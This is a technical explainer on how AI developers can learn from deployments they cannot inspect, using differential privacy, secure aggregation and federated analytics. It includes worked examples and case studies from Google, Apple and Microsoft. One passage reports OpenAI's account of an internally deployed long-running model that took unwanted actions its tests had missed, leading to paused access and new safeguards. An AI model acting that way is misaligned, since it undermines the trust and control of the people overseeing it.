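# Privacy-preserving aggregate usage analysis for AI deployments that developers cannot inspect

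## Which deployments developers can see, and what they need to learn from them

Privacy-preserving usage analysis is a family of methods for learning how people use software without reading what any individual typed. Browser and phone makers adopted these methods in the mid-2010s. The methods now matter to companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These companies find many of their models' faults by observing how people use them, but they can't observe much of this use.

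Three techniques come up often. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can change the probability of a published result, usually by adding random noise. Federated analytics computes statistics over data that stays in many separate places, such as phones or company servers. The newest technique has a language model read conversations, group similar ones, and write a short description of each group.

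Deployments that developers cannot inspect used to run mostly weaker models. In August 2025, Google began selling its Gemini models for data centres with no outside connection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). In early December 2026, Amazon's cloud division began offering Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside customers' own data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The buyers are organisations with strict rules about where their data may go.

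### What reaches the developer

"Developer" here means the company that trained the model, not the programmers who build products on top of it. How much that company sees depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows.

| Kind of deployment | Who runs the machine | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | The developer | Whole conversations, usually kept until the user deletes them |
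| Business traffic with limited retention | The developer or a cloud company | Whole conversations, typically for up to 30 days; often nothing if a cloud company handles the data |
| Business traffic under zero data retention | The developer | Prompts and answers while the model replies; afterwards only safety flags and a few exceptions |
| On-device model | The user, on a phone or laptop | No conversations; on some devices, trends from users who opt in |
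| Self-hosted model with a network link | The customer | Technical signals such as security checks or billing counts |
| Air-gapped system | The customer | Nothing over any network |
| Downloaded open weights | Anyone | Nothing, unless whoever runs the model volunteers it |

Consumer chat is the type of deployment most visible to developers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users control deletion, but if a user allows training, the company may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. So the developer has text it can analyse, and often still has it months later, when someone thinks of a new question.

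Businesses mostly reach a model through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, API traffic is deleted after 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and suspected misuse. OpenAI keeps logs for monitoring abuse for up to 30 days by default, and does not train on API data unless the customer agrees. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon handles the data, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* refers the customer to Amazon for the retention rules. Whether Anthropic can see a question sent to Claude can therefore depend on whether the customer bought access from Anthropic or from Amazon.

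When a model runs on a phone, its developer may see nothing of how it is used, and the phone may keep no record to analyze later. Google's small Gemini Nano model runs inside AICore, a part of the Android system. Google's *About Android AICore* says that sensitive information never leaves the device, and Google's *Gemini Nano* adds that AICore stores no record of inputs or outputs after processing them. Later analysis would therefore have no conversations to read unless the app that called the model had kept its own copy. Apple, by contrast, may collect aggregated trends, including trends about the content that its AI features process, from users who have chosen to share device analytics (Apple, 2026). When a phone passes a harder request to Apple's servers, Apple records the request's approximate size, the feature involved and the time it took, but none of the content.

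Many self-hosted deployments, which run on hardware the customer controls, still connect to the seller. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version of Gemini that lets customers keep all their data on their own premises, but the machine needs a constant internet connection. Google uses the connection for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running. If that signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the signal resumes. Microsoft sells document-reading software that runs on customers' machines and has to send billing data back to the company. These connections could also carry a weekly table of usage totals. The seller would still need the customer's permission and a tool that produces useful totals.

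An air-gapped system has no such link. Google built its air-gapped product to "remain disconnected in perpetuity", and billing runs inside the customer's environment, so consumption does not appear in Google's console. Someone would have to transfer any report out manually after it was approved.

Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download, so the developer may not know that a given deployment exists. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, so even an honest report might describe faults in a modified version rather than in the model the developer released.

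### What zero data retention means

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the developer processes prompts and answers but does not store them. The name leads some people to overestimate what the term guarantees and others to underestimate it.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer's computers still handle the text, since the model runs there, and automated checks can inspect each exchange as it passes. But the developer can't go back to the text later. If it learns in June of a fault it should have looked for in May, it has no exchanges from May to search. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also notes that the company's existing ZDR-compatible safety systems judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks show only across several.

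Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements still allow some data to be kept. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Some features, such as stored files and large batch jobs, aren't covered because they need storage to work. Anthropic may also retain usage statistics when a ZDR customer turns on metrics logging in Claude Code, its programming tool, so some customers who refuse to have their conversations stored are evidently willing to share aggregate data.

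ZDR is not available for every model. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its Fable and Mythos 5 series unless it grants an exception or the customer adopts a newer arrangement that keeps the safety data in the customer's own storage. That arrangement came out of a 2026 dispute over retention.

### Why developers want to watch

The case for monitoring how models are used rests on iterative deployment, in which a developer releases models in stages and corrects the next version and its safeguards based on what it learns from real use. OpenAI has been the strategy's longest-standing and most vocal advocate. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI progresses in continuous steps, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) ranks iterative deployment among the most important things the company has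 figured out.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses a case from inside the company to show that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". OpenAI had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. It paused access after the model did unwanted things that tests before deployment had not captured, and it turned those failures into new tests. It also found that the model followed its instructions less well as sessions grew longer, and that further training on this weakness helped. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

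This is OpenAI's account of its own model, and a company that sells models has reasons to favor the view that releasing them is part of making them safe. Still, the episode is specific enough to be instructive, and the conclusion that testers can only test for what they think of is hard to dispute. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, working on its systems, and the company could look at whole sessions. Without those sessions, it isn't clear how much of the repair would have been possible.

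A developer also cannot study the customers it can see and assume that the rest are similar. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which studied how people use Claude through summaries written by a language model, covered Free and Pro users and left out business customers, including those with zero retention. A hospital's discharge letters or a bank's loan files raise problems that may hardly ever occur in consumer chat.

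### Five uses of deployment data

"Learning from real use" covers several tasks, and a method that works well for one can be useless for another. This section distinguishes five, using invented examples about a developer whose model answers questions from hospital staff.

1. Measuring known patterns: finding out how often something happens that the developer already has a name for. The developer wants to know what share of nurses' questions the model refuses to answer, and whether that share rose after the latest update.
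2. Finding unforeseen patterns: noticing a use or a fault that nobody had thought to count. Night staff turn out to be using the model to convert adult doses into children's doses, a task for which nobody had tested it.
3. Catching rare severe events: learning of a very harmful case even if it happens once in millions of conversations. One evening the model recommends a dose that would kill the patient.
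4. Diagnosing causes: working out why a fault occurs. The wrong doses come from records that give the patient's weight in pounds, which the model has read as kilograms.
5. Checking that a fix worked: comparing behaviour before and after a change. The developer retrains the model and looks at whether dosing errors on records in pounds have become rarer in the hospitals.

OpenAI's episode with the long-running model involved at least the second, fourth and fifth of these. The second, known in the field as the search for "unknown unknowns", was one of the main reasons Tamkin and colleagues gave for building their system. Lists of questions written in advance cannot find unknown unknowns, however many conversations they cover.

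### What an aggregate is, and whom it has to protect

An aggregate is a count, rate or description that covers many conversations and is meant to reveal none of them individually. "The model refused 4% of questions last week" is an aggregate. So is "staff ask for help rewording letters to patients' families", if it summarizes a few hundred conversations.

Aggregate reporting can still reveal information about individuals. If a small clinic reports one conversation about Huntington's disease and has only one patient with the disease, the total exposes that patient. The usual remedy is not to report groups below a certain size.

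Requiring each summary to cover many users does not protect organisations, though, and this matters more for self-hosted deployments than for consumer chat. Suppose 4,000 engineers at a carmaker spend a month asking about batteries for an unannounced delivery van. The summary "users design battery packs for electric vans" exposes none of the engineers and would meet a 1,000-user minimum, but it reveals the van because the developer knows which customer sent it. To keep the van secret, either someone has to merge the carmaker's totals with those of other companies before the developer sees them, or the carmaker has to remove the line, which the developer may have needed.

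A patient's illness and a company's unannounced product call for different protections, and a promise about one doesn't necessarily cover the other. Tamkin and colleagues took a broad view and treated anything that could identify a specific organisation, such as a 15-person business, as private. OpenAI says its customers handle health data and financial records, as well as confidential business plans and proprietary research. Anyone who designs an aggregate must choose the unit of privacy, which may be one conversation, one person or one organisation. Protecting a larger unit requires removing more detail.

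Developers can learn about closed deployments in other ways, such as from a bug report with the conversation attached. But bug reports cover only problems that somebody noticed and was willing to report, and a nurse who does not realise that a dose is wrong will not report it. Regular totals would at least not depend on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to report it.

If the customer ran the analysis itself and sent only aggregates, it is an open question which of the five uses would still be possible. Counting known patterns should be the easiest to keep. Rare severe events and diagnosis seem the hardest, because both may depend on a single conversation, which an aggregate is supposed to hide. A customer that has kept its conversations can still read them, or have a model read them, and report findings that contain no patient information, such as that weights in pounds cause dosing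 errors. How much this helps a developer depends on how much detail the customer can share without identifying someone.

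## Theory: what differential privacy lets an aggregate reveal

Most rules for sharing totals are rules of thumb, such as leaving out groups below a certain size. Suppose a company reports every topic that at least 12 of its staff have raised with its chatbot. An employee who controls 11 accounts can ask about bankruptcy from all of them. If bankruptcy appears in the next report, somebody else asked about it too, and the employee may have a good idea who.

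Differential privacy (DP) adds randomness to the report, so a reader can't be sure what an entry means and can learn only a limited amount about any one user. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that layered heuristic safeguards don't protect users well enough without a formal guarantee. But DP also removes some information, which may be exactly what a developer needs to find faults.

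### The definition

The definition compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular contributor's data and the other doesn't. Such datasets are neighbours. Let M be the partly random procedure that turns a dataset into a report. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

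When δ = 0 and ε = 1, one person's data can make a report at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as it would have been without that data. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the same factor limits how much less likely a person's data can make a report. S can be any set of reports, including all those that would convince a manager that a certain employee is bankrupt, and the limit holds whatever the manager already knows.

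There is no agreement on how small ε should be. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards agency NIST finalised in 2025, calls values up to 1 conservative. It adds that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the upper end of that range have not always found meaningful protection. At ε = 20, the factor e^ε is about 485 million.

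The other number, δ, allows for rare outright failures. Near and Darais note that a procedure that picks one person out of n at random and publishes their data in full can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/n. So δ has to be far smaller than 1/n. On its own, even δ = 0.00001 would permit a procedure that exposed someone in about 3% of reports on 3,000 staff, though sensible procedures don't behave like this.

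Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes the guarantee as a promise that taking part in a study will not affect the person whose data is used, whatever other information is available. The mathematics limits this effect but does not remove it. The promise also covers only the effect of taking part. If a report shows that nearly everyone in a department uses the chatbot to write performance reviews, DP allows readers to draw conclusions about each member, including members whose conversations the analysis left out. It would also allow the carmaker's report to mention electric vans, since thousands of engineers discussed them and no single engineer changes the total much.

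Nor does DP protect the stored conversations. Anyone who steals the logs can ignore the noise in the report.

### Counting with noise

The standard way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism. The customer first works out the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor could change it. If each user counts once, the sensitivity is 1. The customer then draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and adds it to the true count.

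The spread of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, so the probability density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from the true count. Adding or removing one user shifts the distribution by one unit, which changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. This satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and it stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time. If a model failed 2,000 users in a month, the published figure might be 1,998 or 2,001, and the error is negligible. If it failed 3 users, the figure will usually be between 0 and 6, so the developer could conclude that the failure never happens or that it happens twice as often as it does.

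The noise that DP adds doesn't grow with the count, so it is very small relative to counts of common failures and large relative to counts of rare ones. This also matters when checking whether a fix worked. The difference between two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 2, so a fall from 2,000 failures to 1,900 would stand out clearly, while a fall from 3 to 0 could easily be noise.

Nothing anyone does to the noisy figures after publication can weaken the privacy guarantee, provided they don't go back to the original data. This property, called post-processing, lets a customer round the figures, chart them or have a language model write them up, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) do in *URANIA*. The write-up may still be inaccurate. Razeghi (2026) notes in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that a model can reverse a comparison or mention something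 the released figures don't contain, even though the text remains private.

### Repeated reports

A developer will want more than one report. Suppose a company publishes the same count every month for a year, and its staff and their habits don't change. Each month's noise is different, so anyone can average the twelve figures and reduce the error from 1.4 to about 0.4. Together, the twelve reports hide any one person much less well than a single report does.

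Composition theorems bound the total privacy loss across repeated releases. Under basic composition the values of ε add up, so twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 come to ε = 12 for someone whose data is in all of them. Including that person's data could then change the probability of a given set of reports by a factor of up to e^12, or about 163,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

To hold the whole year to ε = 1, the company could give each monthly report an ε of 1/12, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of 17. Quarterly reports would reduce it to 5.7. A single annual report would reduce it to 1.4, but the developer would not learn until December about a fault that appeared in June.

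A report may contain many counts. If each user can fall into only one category, adding or removing a user changes only one count, and the whole table satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1. If a user can appear in five categories, the customer has to add five times the noise or accept a weaker guarantee.

Several variants of DP give a tighter bound on the accumulated privacy loss than adding up ε, which assumes the worst about every report at once. For 365 daily reports at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 36.5, while one variant, zero-concentrated differential privacy, gives about 11 at δ = 0.00001. The variants help mainly when there are many reports, and they make almost no difference for twelve monthly reports at ε = 1.

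### Failures nobody listed

So far the customer has known in advance what to count. A table can then include every listed failure, even those with a true count of zero, and the noise hides which ones those are. This method doesn't work for failures that nobody listed.

*Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) uses a table of device models to explain the problem. If only one user owns a certain model, its row appears only when that user is in the data. The row therefore reveals the user's presence, however much noise the analyst adds to the count.

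The usual answer is to add Laplace noise to the number of users in each group and publish the group only if the result reaches a threshold. A group of one user is the worst case, and the rule may publish it with a probability of at most δ. Laplace noise exceeds a value t with probability ½e^(−εt). Setting that equal to δ gives t = ln(1/(2δ))/ε, and the one real user adds 1. The threshold is therefore

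1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a failure nobody listed in advance has to affect about 12 users before it has an even chance of appearing in the report. With the stricter settings ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0000000001, it has to affect about 224.

The colleague with 11 accounts now has a harder time telling whether anyone else asked about bankruptcy. The topic appears in the report 22% of the time if only those accounts asked about it, and 58% of the time if one real person did too, so seeing it there is a hint that a real person asked but far from proof.

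Desfontaines and colleagues also worked out the best possible rule for cases where each user belongs to one group. If a group has no users, its failure isn't in the data, so the chance of publishing it must be zero. Each added user can raise that chance only as much as the definition of differential privacy allows. The first user raises it to δ, the second to e^ε × δ + δ, and so on. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the two rules compare as follows.

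| Users who met the failure | Chance it appears, simple threshold | Chance it appears, best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.007% | 0.011% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% |
| 12 | 58% | 76% |
| 15 | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The right-hand column is a theorem, so no design can get past it while keeping the same ε, δ and unit of privacy. The restriction is even tighter when δ is zero, because if a failure starts with no chance of appearing in the output, no number of users who encounter it can raise that chance above zero. This means that a failure nobody listed in advance can never appear.

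A developer is therefore much more likely to learn about failures it anticipated than about ones it didn't. Suppose 8 users find that a model misreads scanned forms. If that failure was on the list, the report will show a figure near 8, clearly more than zero. If it wasn't, the chance that it appears in the report is under 2%, even with the best possible rule.

The formula also assumes that everyone who encountered the failure is in the same group. If a language model labels some of the cases "form errors" and others "scanning problems", 14 affected users might be split into two groups of 7, and the developer would probably see neither group.

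Having someone read the conversations and add what they find to the list breaks the guarantee, because the new entries come from private data. Razeghi avoids this by drawing up the list of concepts from public or separate data. The concepts on such a list also keep their meaning from one report to the next, while groups rediscovered each month may not. But the list includes only concepts that someone thought of in advance.

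A report can combine the two approaches. Desfontaines and colleagues describe a table in which unlisted groups must pass the privacy threshold, while the analyst chooses any cut-off for the listed ones. Once an unlisted failure has passed the threshold, its name is public, so the developer can add it to the next month's list and keep counting it even if it becomes rare.

Better design can still help when a user may meet several failures in a month. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026) proved in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* that such cases often have no single best rule for choosing which items to publish. They also improved the noise step in two existing algorithms, and both then published more items under the same privacy guarantee. One was MAD2R, from *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025), which handles cases where each user may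 hold many items and nobody knows the full range of items in advance.

Harrison and Manurangsi also found that a rule that releases only group names can do better than one that also releases noisy counts. A developer searching for unknown faults might therefore ask for names first and counts later.

The rarest failures stay hidden in any case. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a method that puts them all in one leftover category and does not measure it. The most direct way to get a rare failure over the threshold is to gather data for longer or from more customers, but this works only if the failure affects more people.

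### The unit of privacy

The guarantees above all depend on what counts as one contributor. The examples so far have mostly protected one user, but the same ε gives a different guarantee when the contributor is one conversation or a whole organisation. Near and Darais think this choice is in many ways more important than ε.

Their illustration is a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the guarantee protects a single sale, it hides whether the customer bought 610 lattes or 611. It doesn't hide whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, which someone who knew about all the other sales might be able to work out.

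Liu and colleagues protect each conversation separately, so a chatbot user who returns to the same medical problem in 50 conversations gets much weaker protection than one who mentions it once. At ε = 1 per conversation, the guarantee for all 50 together is ε = 50, which gives practically no protection.

Protecting a person, rather than a single record, requires limiting how much each person can contribute. *The Local Model*, from the open-source DP software project OpenDP, gives the example of taxi records in which one person may take up to 10 trips. Protecting the person takes ten times as much noise as protecting a single trip. Similarly, for a count of failed conversations capped at 10 per user, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1.4 when protecting a single conversation to 14 when protecting the user. The cap also discards some of the data from heavy users, who may be the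 ones who encounter faults in long sessions.

As Near and Darais note, a cap that resets each month protects what somebody did in March but not something they do every month. A monthly ε of 1 for "one user in one month" is therefore a weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 for the user across all months.

Protecting a whole organisation is harder still. If a customer may contribute up to 5,000 conversations, hiding all of them in a pooled count takes noise with a standard deviation of about 7,000. The developer can bring this back down to 1.4 by counting the customers that saw a certain failure instead of the conversations in which it occurred. But that count can't reveal a fault that only one customer has.

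The limit follows from the definition. Suppose the developer investigates whenever the pooled report falls in a set S of alarming reports, and accepts a 1% chance of investigating for nothing. If one customer develops a fault, the chance of an alarming report rises to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. The developer will therefore miss the fault at least 97 times out of 100, however good the software that writes the report. This would apply to a hospital that was the only one to record weights in pounds.

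The chance of an alarm can rise quickly as more customers share the fault. It is at most 20% with three customers and at most about 83% with five. The five-customer limit is about 83% because the definition also restricts how fast the chance of no alarm can shrink. A simple noisy count comes very close to that limit.

The same arithmetic applies to a single user. If a model gives one person a lethal answer and the report protects individual users at ε = 1, a developer who accepts the same 1% false-alarm rate will learn of it from the report at most 2.7% of the time, plus a negligible amount for δ. A report that protects each user this strongly therefore can't be used to catch rare severe events, one of the five uses. Diagnosis is also harder because, as Dwork says, the analyst has to accept never seeing the raw data.

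A customer that reads its own conversations can still tell the developer about the lethal answer, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover that disclosure, so the customer has to judge for itself whether what it shares identifies anyone. The customer can also choose a guarantee that protects each of its users but doesn't hide patterns specific to the customer. If 300 of its users encounter a fault that occurs at no other customer, a report with that guarantee will show the fault clearly.

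### Who adds the noise

How much the sources must trust the aggregator depends on who adds the noise. In the central model, every source sends its true answer to one aggregator, which adds noise once to the total and publishes the result, so the sources have to trust it with their raw answers. In the local model, each source randomises its own answer before sending it, so even a dishonest aggregator learns little about any one source.

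Randomised response, which survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions, is the simplest local method. Suppose 40 customers each answer whether they saw a certain failure this month, with ε = 1. Each gives the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer 27% of the time, so anyone who answers "yes" can plausibly deny having seen the failure.

The developer knows these odds and can correct for them. If nobody saw the failure, about 10.8 of the 40 customers will still say yes. If ten saw it, about 15.4 will. The developer subtracts 10.8 from the number of yeses and divides by 0.46. This estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 6 customers, compared with 1.4 under the central model. If ten customers were affected, an estimate of 4 or 16 would be ordinary.

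Randomised response works much better for phones because its error grows only with the square root of the number of sources. With 10 million phones, the error is about 3,000, or 0.03% of the total, which is acceptable to a phone maker. A company that sells self-hosted models to 40 banks has too few sources to make the relative error that small.

For data about users, each bank can act as a central aggregator for its own staff, since it already holds their conversations. It counts the affected users, adds Laplace noise at ε = 1, and sends the result to the developer. The sum of 40 banks' counts has an error of about 9 users, which hardly matters if the true total is 2,000. This protects the staff from the developer, but the developer still sees each bank's noisy count.

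Hiding the banks as well requires combining their answers. If each bank randomises its answer alone and sends it directly, the error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of banks under any scheme. Cryptography and secure hardware can avoid this growth by letting the banks compute one total together and add noise to it once, without any bank showing its answer to an aggregator.

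## Theory and system design: computing totals without collecting conversations

If forty banks want to report one total without any bank revealing its own figure, they need a way to compute the sum together. Phone makers faced this problem first, with millions of phones, and built most of the federated analytics systems described here.

### How a federated query runs

*Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) explains the method through Now Playing, a Google Pixel feature that names songs playing nearby. The phone matches the sound against a database stored on the phone, so Google doesn't learn which songs people hear. Google's engineers still needed to know which songs came up most, because a phone can only recognise songs in the database.

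To find out, Google's server contacts several hundred phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and whose owners have agreed to share diagnostic data. Each phone works out how often it has recognised each song, encrypts the answer and sends it back. The server can decrypt only the total for the whole group, not any single answer, and the engineers see only that total. The first time they changed the database based on these totals, song recognition rose by 5% across all Pixel phones.

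Google's engineers have also tested models this way, by sending a candidate model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, to people's phones. Each phone compared the model's next-word predictions with what its owner had typed and returned only a score. A developer could check a fix by scoring the old and new models on real text and comparing the averages. But next-word prediction is unusually easy to score, because the word the person typed is the right answer. A hospital's server has no such right answer for a reply to a nurse, so a person or a program has to judge the reply.

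Conversations are also hard to count. *LAFA* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns plain-language questions into federated queries, but it assumes that every device holds a record with the same known fields, such as salary and job. Conversations have no such fields, so before a site can count anything, it has to answer a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the topic was or whether the user was frustrated. Tamkin and colleagues call such a question a facet.

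### Adding up numbers that nobody else can read

The encryption in the Now Playing example is called secure aggregation. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) build it up from a simple trick with random numbers.

Suppose three hospitals have each counted how often a model misread a patient's weight last month. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 999, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so only the last three digits matter.

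| Hospital | True count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 417 + 862 | 291 |
| B | 30 | − 417 + 250 | 863 |
| C | 5 | − 862 − 250 | 893 |
| Total | 47 | 0 | 2,047, which wraps around to 47 |

The developer receives 291, 863 and 893. Without the masks, the developer cannot learn anything about A's count from 291, because for every possible count there is an equally likely mask that would have produced 291. When the developer adds the three numbers, the masks cancel, leaving the correct total.

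If hospital C's connection fails, the other two numbers add up to 154 instead of 42, because C was supposed to cancel two of the masks. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, each participant splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces and gives one piece to each of the others. If enough of the others stay connected, they can pool their pieces so that the server can remove the missing participant's masks.

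With that repair, if C's masked number was merely late, the server would have both the number and its masks, and could work out that C had 5 cases. Each participant therefore adds a second random number of its own. For any one participant, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the second number, but never both. The finished protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out.

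Much of this machinery exists because phones go offline without warning and can't verify each other's identity. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the server's work in rebuilding masks also grows with the square of the number of users. Secure aggregation should be easier for forty corporate servers than it was for Google's phones, because the servers form only 780 pairs, are usually switched on, and belong to companies that can verify each other by ordinary means.

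The method hides the individual numbers, but participants can still learn something about them from the total. Hospital A can subtract its own 12 from the total of 47 and learn that the other two had 35 cases between them. A developer that secretly controlled two of the three participants could work out the third's count exactly. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists such fake participants among the weaknesses of this kind of cryptography.

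Adding noise deals with this, and the participants can do it together. Each one adds a little noise before applying its masks, so the total has as much noise as a trusted aggregator would have added. For 40 banks at ε = 1, each bank's noise would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2. The privacy guarantee is weaker if some of the banks are fake, because whoever runs them knows the noise they added.

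Secure aggregation also requires every site to fill in the same list of numbers, so it can't reveal a fault that nobody listed.

### What phones and browsers have reported since 2014

In the first large systems, each device added noise to its own answer. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes one that Google built into its Chrome browser, partly to look for malicious software that changes people's homepages. The browser stores one noisy answer and bases all its later reports on it, so that no one can average away the noise over many reports.

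About 14 million browsers reported each day, but the analysis could detect a homepage only if more than 14,000 of them shared it. By the threshold formula in the theory section, an aggregator that held the true answers could have published a homepage shared by about 21 browsers, with the same ε per report and a δ of 0.00001. The system still found 31 unexpected homepages. Unlike later designs, it also let Google search old reports for a homepage it had only just heard of, without collecting anything new or weakening the privacy guarantee.

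Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes a similar system from 2017 that covered hundreds of millions of users. It counted popular emojis and websites that drained the battery, with ε = 4 for each event. It also looked for words missing from the keyboard's dictionary, and found slang, celebrity names, and truncated words such as "lov", "th" and "kno". Apple concluded that people were accidentally tapping the left-most suggestion, which added a space instead of the last letter.

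The keyboard case is encouraging because the totals exposed a fault that nobody had listed and pointed to its cause. But a few letters were enough to show what had gone wrong, and such a short excerpt from a long chatbot conversation would rarely be enough.

Microsoft measured how long people spend in each Windows app by adding noise to the data on their devices before collecting it. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) reports a guarantee of ε = 1.672 for each six-hour collection period, however many apps a person uses. If the noise were independent each time, the four periods in a day would bring the total to about 6.7. The devices therefore reuse stored answers, as Chrome did, and round the usage times so that small changes don't trigger a new answer.

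When devices reuse answers, a change in an answer can reveal that the owner's habits have changed, so the devices also flip some answers at random. In a month of data on 3 million users, Ding and colleagues found that more than 2 million people shared the most common pattern of answers. Between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern that at most one other person shared.

Users had to take much of this on trust. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) called on Apple to fully disclose its implementation and privacy settings, and to set meaningful limits on privacy loss per day and over a device's lifetime.

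Google's keyboard team has since stopped adding noise on the phone and switched to a system that outsiders can check. The old method for discovering new words took weeks and guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day if the server inspected individual reports. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, at ε = 1.1 per device per week. It adds the noise centrally, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents.

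### Apple's polls about AI features

In 2025 Apple explained how it adds noise on the device when it collects usage data from Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. One of them, Genmoji, draws a custom emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple polls randomly chosen devices whose owners share analytics to find out whether those owners have used a certain fragment of a description. A device sometimes sends the true result, and sometimes sends another fragment chosen at random or reports no match. Apple sets the noise level so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it. It uses the common descriptions to check how well its models handle real requests.

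Polling for fragments doesn't work for whole emails, so Apple has a language model invent emails, such as one asking whether you would like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. Apple turns each invented email into a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length, and sends these lists to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends back a noisy vote for the invented email that matches most closely. Apple learns which invented emails got the most votes and can write variations on them for the next round, for example by replacing tennis with soccer.

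Apple gets realistic test emails this way without reading anyone's mail. The votes show what people write about but don't show whether a summary of a real email was wrong. Apple can look for errors by running its summariser on the invented emails, though it will miss any caused by something those emails lack.

### Google's Recorder system

Google went further in October 2025 and had a language model read what people had said. Recorder is a Pixel app that transcribes and summarises recordings. Its developers wanted to know whether people were recording reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings, and they couldn't learn this from ordinary usage counts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the system.

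1. A phone whose owner has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone" selects some transcripts.
2. The phone obtains an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs inside a TEE. Using attestation, the phone checks that the key comes from the expected program and that this program appears in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the transcripts and uploads them with an access policy, which names the programs that may process them and the privacy settings those programs must use.
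4. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs named in the policy, and only if they are running inside TEEs.
5. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, reads each transcript inside a TEE and assigns it a topic.
6. Another program counts the topics, adds noise at ε = 1, and releases a histogram. Google sees only the histogram.

Google has published the source code, and anyone can compile it and check that the result matches the program in the log. This answers much of the 2017 complaint about Apple. The log doesn't stop Google from approving a program that copies transcripts out, but it ensures that such a program would leave public evidence. It therefore protects users only if someone outside Google monitors it.

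In the white paper *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. A user therefore gets the full protection only if the phone uploads once per reporting period. The team planned to let the system group a user's uploads together. Lagzdin and Ramage's account, which the white paper accompanies, describes the guarantee less precisely as protecting each user.

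*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system built by Meta that also combines computation on the device with TEEs on the server.

### Why the analyst can change the question

The access policy fixes the counting program and its values of ε and δ, but not the prompt that specifies what Gemma should look for. An analyst can therefore switch from asking about topics to asking whether users are frustrated without new approval from the phones.

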